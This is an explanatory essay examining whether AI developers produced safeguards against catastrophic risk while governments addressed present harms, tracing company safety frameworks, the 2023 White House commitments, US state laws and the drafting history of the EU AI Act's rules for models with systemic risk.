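# Do AI developers guard against catastrophe and governments against present harm? The counterexamples

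## The claimed split and what would count against it

AI safety is the work of making harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. The harms range from a fake sexual image of a classmate to an engineered epidemic. To prevent or limit them, companies write policies, legislatures pass laws, courts award damages, and researchers and campaigners propose tests and press for rules. According to a common account of the years 2019 to 2026, developers of the most capable AI systems produced the safeguards against catastrophe, while states, courts and civil society produced those against harms that were already occurring. This claim, the split for short, has real evidence behind it, but there are also conspicuous apparent exceptions, including the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law on the most advanced models. Whether these exceptions refute the claim depends on what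 it means, and it could mean at least four different things.

### The terms

A safeguard is a rule, commitment, test or technical measure meant to make an AI harm less likely or less severe. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, described one such safeguard, a separate model that filters for harmful prompts and replies. A measure counts as a safeguard even if it works badly.

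Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from AI, for instance through weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A model that could guide an amateur in making a pathogen would pose such a risk. Definitions differ on how large the damage must be. Anthropic's definition refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and which would not have occurred without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses a similar economic figure but gives no number of victims, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack with an AI-designed toxin that killed 80 people could therefore count as a catastrophe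 in California but would fall well short of one under Anthropic's definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the American state bills all use high casualty or damage figures, while the European Union also includes violations of rights and harm to the environment.

Present harm is harm that AI systems already cause to identifiable people, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool or a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video.

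Catastrophe and present harm can overlap, since the first term sorts harms by size and the second by whether they have begun. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) placed the severe risks that concerned Google DeepMind "beyond the reach of present-day models". It matters more now. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. If someone used such a model for an attack that cost billions of dollars, the harm would be both present and catastrophic. It makes sense to class such a case as catastrophic risk, because the laws and company policies measure harm by size.

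A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators chose the amount of computation used to train a model as a measurable stand-in for its capability. This is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 times 2.5. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A machine that performed a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach it. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, a tenth as high. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The think tank Brookings estimated in *What is California's AI safety law?* that the law covers about five to eight companies.

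A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, defines a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. A language model from 2018 is at the first level. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second, because the some information it could give about weapons was too unreliable, or added too little to what a search engine offers, to be of much use. A model reaches the third level if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it achieves a 50% success rate on tasks that test whether it could replicate itself without human help. Each level requires security measures against theft of the model and sets conditions for its release. Anthropic committed to pause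 training or delay release if its models outgrew its ability to meet these requirements.

### The evidence for the split

On the side of catastrophic risk, the evidence is the run of first frameworks from three leading developers:

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a statement for the British AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic described itself as the first major AI company to issue one.
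- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published its framework, which grades models from "low" to "critical" on cybersecurity, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on persuasion and on autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower with protections in place, and would go on developing only those that scored "high" or lower.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind published its framework. It defines "critical capability levels", the least ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Dragan and colleagues promised tests frequent enough to give warning before a model reached such a level.

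The early rules on present harm came from American states and one city:

- March 2019: Virginia extended its law on "revenge porn" to deepfakes, realistic images or videos that software has fabricated. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* lists Virginia as the first state to do so.
- June and October 2019: Texas, as LexisNexis records, made it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. California gave victims of pornographic deepfakes a right to sue and passed a separate law against deepfakes in campaigns, which, Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) noted, would lapse at the start of 2023.
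- 1 January 2020: the State of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* took effect. An employer who has software analyse video interviews must tell applicants, explain how the software works and obtain their consent.
- 5 July 2023: New York City set this date for enforcing its Local Law 144 of 2021, which, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page of the city's consumer and worker protection department, bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year.
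- 13 October 2025: the Governor of California (2025) announced a law under which companion chatbots, programs that people use for company and conversation, need protocols for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

The companies themselves drew the line between the two kinds of harm. Anthropic limited the commitments in its policy to catastrophic risk, described its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity as complementary, and assured customers that the policy would not change how they used Claude. Other developers followed, and the second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than twice as many as the year before. Governments moved more slowly on catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report's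 2026 edition found that only a limited number of jurisdictions had begun to turn risk management into formal requirements.

These cases make the split plausible but don't establish it, since anyone can assemble a list of cases that fit. Even these documents contain some contrary evidence. Anthropic's policy includes measures for models that it did not consider a catastrophic risk, such as a usage policy and a filter for harmful prompts. Anthropic justified these measures by the "trust and safety, legal, and ethical risks" of releasing a model, which are largely present risks. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited the safety framework approach to ARC Evals, then the model-testing team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. It also acknowledged policy proposals from the British, European and American governments, and an overlap with promises that it and other companies had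 made at the White House in July 2023.

### Four versions of the claim

| Version | What it asserts | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Exclusive | No other actor produced safeguards of that kind | One clear case |
| (b) Tendency | Most came from the named actor | A count in which most did not |
| (c) Priority | The named actor came first | An earlier date for another actor |
| (d) Content | Developers supplied the substance of catastrophic-risk rules, even where states enacted them | A comparison of texts that traces the substance elsewhere |

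The sentence "developers produced the safeguards against catastrophe" most naturally suggests the exclusive version, which is also the easiest to refute. One state law against catastrophic risk or one company measure against present harm would be enough, provided that it really is a safeguard and that the state or company really originated it. Anthropic's filter may already be such a counterexample. But refuting the exclusive version would not refute the weaker ones, so on its own it would show little.

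A single exception doesn't refute the claim if it describes only a tendency. Testing that version requires a count, and the result may depend on what counts as one safeguard. Twelve similar frameworks could count as twelve safeguards or as one. Deepfake laws raise the same problem, since MultiState lists Hawaii and Georgia after Virginia and California, then a faster run of states from 2023. Merging the copies would lower the totals for both developers and governments, but not necessarily equally. A plain count also gives a statute with penalties the same weight as a promise that its author can rewrite. That matters because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

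The priority version, about who acted first, can be tested by comparing dates for each harm. For present harm, a company ban on sexual deepfakes from before March 2019 would count against it. For catastrophe, so would action against AI catastrophe by a government before September 2023. The White House promises came two months earlier, but companies made them after a government brought them together, so which side they count for depends on how one divides the credit among whoever asked for a safeguard, wrote it, made it binding, carries it out and checks it. It is also unclear which date should count, since the Alignment Research Center first had the idea of a responsible scaling policy and Anthropic was the first major company to adopt one. Claims to be first also need checking. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's chatbot law, titled its press release *First-in-the-Nation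 AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) ranks California second, after New York, among states that regulate companion bots, and first only in requiring specific safety protocols.

The content version concerns only catastrophic risk, and it is the one that recent state laws seem to support. California's legislature stated in the findings of its 2025 law that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice. Brookings concluded that much of the law codifies what large companies already claim to do. CSIS saw the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed.

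A law can resemble a company text without being derived from it, however, so a comparison of texts has to rule out other explanations. A company text can be a source for a law only if it is older. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new tier of capability levels to its framework in April 2026, which cannot have shaped a statute that California's governor signed the previous September. Laws may also influence company texts. The Future of Life Institute observed companies publishing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and CSIS describes the process as a "coevolution" of governments and companies. A statute may also end up close to company practice because objections removed everything else, rather than because legislators borrowed from it. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have obliged developers to be able to shut their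 models down completely, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. Only borrowing fits the claim that developers supplied the substance, and distinguishing it from removal requires the drafts as well as the final text.

An invented case shows how one law can refute the exclusive version and support the content version. In 2024 a developer called Northlake publishes a policy to test every new model for help with biological weapons, withhold any model that gives more help than a textbook, and publish a summary of the results. No government has asked for this. Two years later a state legislature copies the policy into law almost word for word, extends it to every developer above 10^26 operations, and sets a fine of $1 million for each breach.

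The exclusive version is now false, because a state has produced a safeguard against catastrophic risk, and it binds Northlake's competitors, who had promised nothing. The statute supports the content version, since each of its three precautions appeared first in a developer's policy. The priority version also survives, because the policy dates from 2024 and the statute from 2026. For the tendency version, the statute is only one counterexample. Anyone who replies that Northlake really wrote the statute is defending the content version instead of the exclusive one, and would need to compare the statute's text with the policy's.

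Small changes to the story would alter the verdicts. If the legislature added a yearly inspection by an outside auditor, which Northlake never offered, the content version would fail for that duty and hold for the rest. If Northlake had taken its whole policy from a research charity's 2023 proposal, the substance would have come from civil society, and Northlake would only have been the first company to adopt it.

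## How to decide who produced a safeguard

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made joint promises about AI safety at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, classes the promises as "enacted by a private-sector company". An Associated Press story from the same day, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), called them safeguards "brokered by" President Biden's administration. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone counting safeguards would credit developers if they relied on the archive and government if they relied on the news story. To avoid this, it helps to list the separate jobs involved in producing a safeguard and ask who did each one.

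### The five roles

Political scientists faced the same problem with the voluntary codes that multinational companies adopted on labour, the environment and human rights. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) placed some fifty such schemes on a triangle whose corners represent states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The larger an actor's share in governing a scheme, the closer the scheme is to that actor's corner. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's response to the Bhopal disaster, lies in the firms' corner. The Forest Stewardship Council, which promotes sustainable forestry, lies between firms and NGOs.

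A single point on a triangle does not show that actors typically play different roles in different parts of a scheme and at different times, as Abbott and Snidal concede in a footnote. Their article also lists the functions of regulation: making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. The five roles are adapted from this list. Whoever writes a safeguard makes the rule, whoever carries it out implements it, and checking covers monitoring, judgement and sanctions. Abbott and Snidal studied voluntary standards, so they did not need to ask who made a standard binding. That question matters for AI because some safeguards are promises and others are statutes. It also matters who asked for a safeguard, since governments often act as what Abbott and Snidal call orchestrators, convening and persuading companies instead of commanding them.

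| Role | What it covers | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | Demanding or proposing the safeguard | A letter, speech or proposal older than the safeguard |
| Wrote it | Choosing the content | Drafts, or an older text with the same substance |
| Made it binding | Attaching a legal duty or penalty | The statute, order or contract |
| Carries it out | Testing, filtering, reporting and so on | Evidence of the practice itself |
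| Checks it | Finding out whether anyone did the work, and penalising failure | An audit, inspection or court record |

The entry for each role is "developer", "state", "civil society", "mixed", "unproven" or "nobody". Civil society is as broad here as Abbott and Snidal's NGO category, which covers every private actor except the regulated firms, so it includes academics and journalists. "Mixed" requires a document showing that two kinds of actor each did a substantial part of the job. The entry is "unproven" if no document settles the matter, and "nobody" if the job was not done.

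The entries can differ, as in the invented example of Northlake. Northlake, a developer, wrote a testing policy, and a legislature made it binding by copying it into law. Northlake and its competitors carry out the policy, and the state checks their compliance and can fine them.

### Choices that change the answer

The duties in a statute may have different origins. A single entry for the whole law would then often be "mixed", which is true but uninformative. It is better to code duties separately where their origins differ and to group those with the same origin. The drawback is that duties are a poor unit for counting, because a legislature that spread one duty over five clauses would seem to have produced five safeguards.

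Credit is harder to assign when a government has threatened legislation. Companies sometimes promise something because they expect a law, and Abbott and Snidal cite firms that adopted largely symbolic codes to avert one. The state should get credit for asking for a safeguard if an official made the threat before the company acted and directed it at the same harm. It shouldn't get credit for writing the safeguard, because the company still chose what to offer, or for making it binding, because nobody could enforce it. The state should get no credit if the company acted only on a general expectation that regulation was coming. Otherwise almost any company measure of recent years would count as partly the government's, and no evidence could show that developers had acted by themselves.

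When an official adopts a company's wording, the company gets credit for writing it and the state gets credit for making it binding. The state's contribution is real, and Abbott and Snidal include "ratifying or scaling up successful approaches" among the techniques of orchestration. If the official also lowers a threshold or adds an audit, the state gets credit for that change. The same rule applies when companies adopt a public body's standards. Banks signed the Equator Principles, but much of the credit for the content should go to the International Finance Corporation, an arm of the World Bank, because the principles are built on its environmental and social standards.

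### The White House commitments, role by role

The promises of July 2023 are a good test because they covered both kinds of harm, sometimes in one clause. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers attack a model to find out what it can be made to do. The testers were to look at biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, control of physical systems and the ability of models to copy themselves, as well as bias and discrimination. The companies also promised to share information about risks, guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what models can and cannot do. Another commitment was to research societal risks, including bias, privacy and the protection of children. The eighth commitment, to apply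 AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, is not a safeguard.

The government asked for the commitments. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden recalled that he and Vice President Harris had met the company leaders two months earlier to stress their responsibility for making safe products. The companies took some initiative by requesting a further meeting on cybersecurity threats, but that doesn't count as producing a safeguard. Harris also consulted consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that July, but the White House did not attribute any of the commitments' wording to them.

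Who wrote the text is unproven. The White House published it and consulted 20 foreign governments about it, but named no drafter in its fact sheets or in Biden's speech. A phrase such as "the safeguards the White House designed" therefore credits the convener with the text without a draft to support it. The mistake is easy to make because people call these the White House commitments. The content gives little help. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, many of the commitments concerned issues that the companies were likely to work on anyway. That would fit a text written by the companies or one written by officials who asked only for what they expected to get.

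The commitments were not binding. When Biden announced those of the first seven companies, he said that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". The White House also announced an executive order and plans for legislation. Eight more companies signed two months later, in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action". These statements don't prove that the first seven companies agreed under threat of regulation, because none came before the July announcement. The other eight had heard the plans for legislation before they signed, so they may have agreed under such a threat.

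The developers carry out the commitments, with independent experts doing part of the testing. AGORA's label could lead a reader to credit the companies with everything else too. Crediting whoever signed is a common mistake, recognizable when a list of signatories is the only evidence of authorship. A signature also doesn't prove that the signatory is doing anything. The July commitments applied to models more powerful than any then released, so they covered no model on the market on the day of the ceremony. For the September group, the threshold was each company's own most advanced model. The announcement is therefore evidence only that the companies promised safety testing.

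The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept their word. The third-party oversight mentioned in the Associated Press story covered only the companies' AI systems. Journalists and academics later did some checking on their own initiative, so civil society partly fills this role, though it has no power to demand evidence.

These entries are the same for biological weapons as for bias. Two months before Anthropic published the first company framework, a government asked for safeguards against catastrophe, and in the same document developers promised measures against present harm. This is evidence against the strictest version of the split, in which only developers produced safeguards against catastrophe and only governments produced safeguards against present harm. The evidence is limited because the promises were unenforced.

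### What the companies did afterwards

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check. The researchers graded all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and gave each company one point or zero on each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

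The evidence was what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore means the researchers did not find enough public proof, not that the company did nothing. The companies had never promised to publish such proof, except in the commitment on public reporting.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Since both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company would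 have done without the White House. The study has no scores from before the signing, so it can't separate that part from the effect of the commitments.

The differences between commitments were even larger. The averages in this table come from Wang and colleagues, while the sorting by harm comes from applying the definitions of catastrophic risk and present harm to each commitment.

| Commitment | Main harm addressed | Average score |
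|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Present | 92% |
| Public reporting | Both | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Mostly present | 55% |
| Sharing information | Both | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Both | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Neither | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Both | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Mostly catastrophic | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir's score. The introduction gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, but Palantir has all three points in the detailed scores, which raises the average to 23%.

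In the table, developers do best on present harm and worst on catastrophe, which reverses the split, but there are reasons not to take these scores at face value. Half of the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got the points for marking such content, although the other half still averaged 84%. Some signatories barely develop models and so have few weights to protect, while those that do develop them have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. Restricting the comparison to the six Forum members removes most of the companies without frontier models, but a gap remains. The six average 44% for securing weights and 75% for research on societal risks.

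The standards of proof also differed. To earn the point for the range of its red-teaming, a company had to show that it tested for every danger named in the commitment, and only OpenAI and Anthropic did. "Protecting children" was so vague that the researchers accepted any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So we can't judge from the scores which kind of harm companies took more seriously. A signature is also weak evidence of practice, since the researchers found adequate public proof for only a little over half of the 480 combinations.

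The study's scores also depend on the unit of counting. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much in a company's total. If each commitment counted equally, the overall average would fall from 53% to 49%.

An earlier check, which Wang and colleagues summarise, reached broadly similar conclusions. A year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing, public reporting and the reporting of flaws by outsiders. Some companies have also published their own accounts. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic's, which matches each commitment to the company's actions, but reject some claims by others. Salesforce, for instance, took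 credit for a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI systems.

The Biden administration, which had asked for the commitments, left office in January 2025. After Donald Trump's election victory, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with policymakers. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the commitments. The companies had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

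## How the EU AI Act came to cover models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act seems to be the clearest exception to the pattern of developers guarding against catastrophe and governments against present harm. It legally requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that include new weapons and models that copy themselves. But the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, included no such requirement in its original proposal of 21 April 2021. The stricter rules for the most capable models took shape in the last ten weeks of a negotiation that ran for more than two and a half years. The successive drafts are good evidence of where those rules came from.

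### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, reports that the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. A company selling CV-screening software would have to meet the strict rules, while the developer of the model inside it would only have to cooperate. The Commission was thinking mostly of models trained for one task, such as classifying images. Its proposal had no category for a model that could screen CVs, write code and explain chemistry until somebody chose a use for it.

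EU governments noticed the gap in the AI Act's coverage of general-purpose AI before ChatGPT drew attention to it. They negotiate in the Council of the EU, whose presidency passes to another member state every six months. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in 2021, but France's included it. The French presidency's draft of May 2022 defined a general-purpose AI system as one intended for "generally applicable functions" such as translation, image recognition and answering questions (Council of the EU, 2022).

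The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch of ChatGPT, but ambassadors had agreed the text on 18 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would apply some of the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, once the Commission had worked out how in a further legal act. Member states would keep "the final say". A provider could avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

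Industry groups resisted even this modest version. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to leaving such a central question to the Commission. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, argued that broad rules for general-purpose systems were inconsistent with regulating by risk.

The European Parliament moved more slowly and so had time to react to ChatGPT. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position added Article 28b on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many purposes. EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of law, shows no corresponding text in the Commission's original proposal.

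A provider releasing any foundation model, even a free and open-source one, would first have had to show that it had identified and reduced "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to test the model extensively (for instance with independent experts), document the risks it could not remove, and register the model in an EU database. The article set no threshold of size or capability, so a start-up's first foundation model would have faced the same basic duties as GPT-4.

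### The tiers and the revolt against them

Once the Council and Parliament each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in "trilogues" to agree on a common text. The Council presidency negotiates for the governments and needs a mandate from their ambassadors, so a few large countries can hold up a deal. Officials look for compromises at technical meetings between trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must approve the result.

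The idea of tiers came up at trilogue meetings on 2 and 3 October 2023. The Commission suggested it orally, according to a report by the news outlet Contexte, relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact might also need evaluations or outside audits. The dividing line between the tiers was "not yet clear", but one source told Contexte that size could be a criterion.

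Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a more detailed plan for the trilogue of 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three AI companies, describes it. All foundation models would have transparency duties, "very capable" ones would have further duties if their training used enough computation, and separate rules would cover general-purpose systems with many users. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, and agreement seemed near. On 7 November, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain also proposed that the Commission alone should enforce some of these duties and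 could demand access to models to investigate.

Then France and Germany asked for the whole approach to be withdrawn, and Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room, he would have put the chance of success at 0% or 10%. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that it called for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, and Silicon UK quotes its phrase, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three countries also wanted no sanctions at first, according to a Euractiv report relayed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. Fortune (2023) explained that under their plan the law would cover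 the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

Neither side could now win alone. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that legal rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council, while Parliament rejected the alternative. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress.

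### How the threshold changed

The next day the Spanish presidency sent ambassadors a compromise in Council document 16097/23, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which introduced the category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The law would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^26 FLOPs. It would separately presume that a model had a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The AI Office, a new body within the Commission, could also classify a model as having systemic risk, either by its own decision or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

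A provider whose model crossed a threshold would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk. If the Commission found the argument too weak, the classification would stand.

The three dissenting governments got part of what they wanted. The presidency described the obligations in its own text as "very limited", and providers could show that they met them by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. But the joint paper had proposed a code instead of legal duties, and under the compromise providers who declined to follow the code would still have to prove compliance in some other way.

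The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and lasted more than 37 hours, with a break. Agence Europe reports that negotiators settled the question of foundation models in the first 22 hours and reached the full deal shortly before midnight on Friday 8 December. It judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", which is fair with regard to binding duties. But Parliament had wanted to require risk mitigation for every foundation model and secured it only for the top tier.

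| Text | Models covered | What triggers stricter duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None as such | Nothing |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses | Nothing further |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Nothing based on size or capability |
| Spanish plan, October 2023 | All foundation models | Training compute; number of users for systems |
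| Compromise draft, 28 November 2023 | All general-purpose models | More than 10^26 FLOPs, 10,000 business users, or a decision by the AI Office |
| Deal, 8 December 2023 | General-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source ones | More than 10^25 FLOPs, or designation |

The deal lowered the threshold for the presumption to 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the figure in the November draft. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators had discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. There is no proof of who proposed the final value. The number of business users no longer had a separate role and became one of several factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model, along with the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of end users.

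The Commission also gained the power to amend the threshold and add other indicators as technology changes. The November draft used implementing acts for this, which the presidency preferred because they involve member states more closely. The deal uses delegated acts instead, as a concession to Parliament.

This power matters because training compute is only a rough measure of danger. The European AI Forum predicted that a fixed threshold would need constant updating and be easy to evade. It also denied any correlation between compute and capability beyond sheer size, which was an overstatement, since developers had obtained much of their models' improvement by scaling them up. But *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold would "decay over time".

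Researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, wanted to measure a model's actual impact instead, for example by counting its paying customers or the applications built on it. Their criterion would direct scrutiny to the models that most people depend on. For catastrophic risk, however, compute has a large practical advantage because a developer can calculate it before release. Customers can be counted only afterwards, which might be too late for a model that can help someone make a weapon. The Commission can still designate dangerous models below the compute threshold, provided that it learns of them in time.

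### What the law demands, and against which risks

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training content. Models under a free and open-source licence escape some of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

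- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- track serious incidents, report them to the authorities and take corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The November draft required evaluation of all general-purpose models, but at the last moment negotiators limited the requirement to models with systemic risk. TNW's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) reported that the deal left the detailed measures to codes of practice, which companies, scientists and civil society would develop with the Commission.

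The definition of systemic risk changed too. The November draft defined it as a risk of serious damage to "products, capital and services" and to society, including national security and public health. The presidency's draft of 7 December, on which the Grenoble analysis relies, added fundamental rights. A systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It significantly affects the EU market because of its reach, and has actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread at scale through products built on the model.

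The Act's definition of systemic risk covers much more than catastrophe. Its explanatory text lists major accidents and easier weapons development, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Unlike California's law, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A model that spread discriminatory content through recruitment software across Europe could therefore pose a systemic risk without physically injuring anyone.

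The definition may be too narrow because it requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. If regulators read "specific" strictly, they might exclude a familiar risk even if it had grown far worse. The more natural reading would include risks that become systemic only in the most advanced models, since the examples would otherwise make little sense.

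The same duties cover both catastrophic and present harm. They count as a safeguard against catastrophe because they require mitigating risks that include weapons, cyberattack and self-replication. They also belong under present harm, because European legislators declined to separate catastrophic risk from discrimination and disinformation.

### Who lobbied for and against

In *The European AI Act is here!*, Thierry Breton (2023), the commissioner who announced the deal, complained that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU from regulating. He did not name the companies, and most of the opponents named in the documents are European.

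Stanford CRFM recorded in its 1 December survey of positions that the French developer Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the cost of compliance. Other developers of foundation models opposed the two tiers through DigitalEurope, a trade association. Fortune reported that a Mistral cofounder, Cédric O, was leading its lobbying, and described the German government as an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha, a developer with funding from SAP and Bosch. France and Germany argued that companies such as Mistral would suffer. The interests of local developers probably shaped the governments' position, but this evidence doesn't prove that a company drafted the joint paper.

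Aleph Alpha publicly opposed some rules for foundation models and supported others. With two smaller companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, it joined the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which rejected the compute threshold and warned of bureaucracy. The statement also proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. For closed models, it added regular attacks by testers vetted by the AI Office, a system to mitigate risks "also covering possible systemic risks", and independent audits after release. Developers that published their models and documentation would have been exempt from these extra duties, so the heaviest burden would have fallen on companies such as OpenAI, which released GPT-4 only through controlled access. Even so, developers were asking for binding rules, and their proposal went further on outside audits than the deal did.

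Some other companies supported regulation. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements for foundation models. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* gives a reason such firms might want them. Without duties on the original developer, firms that build on a model could be left responsible for flaws they cannot fix.

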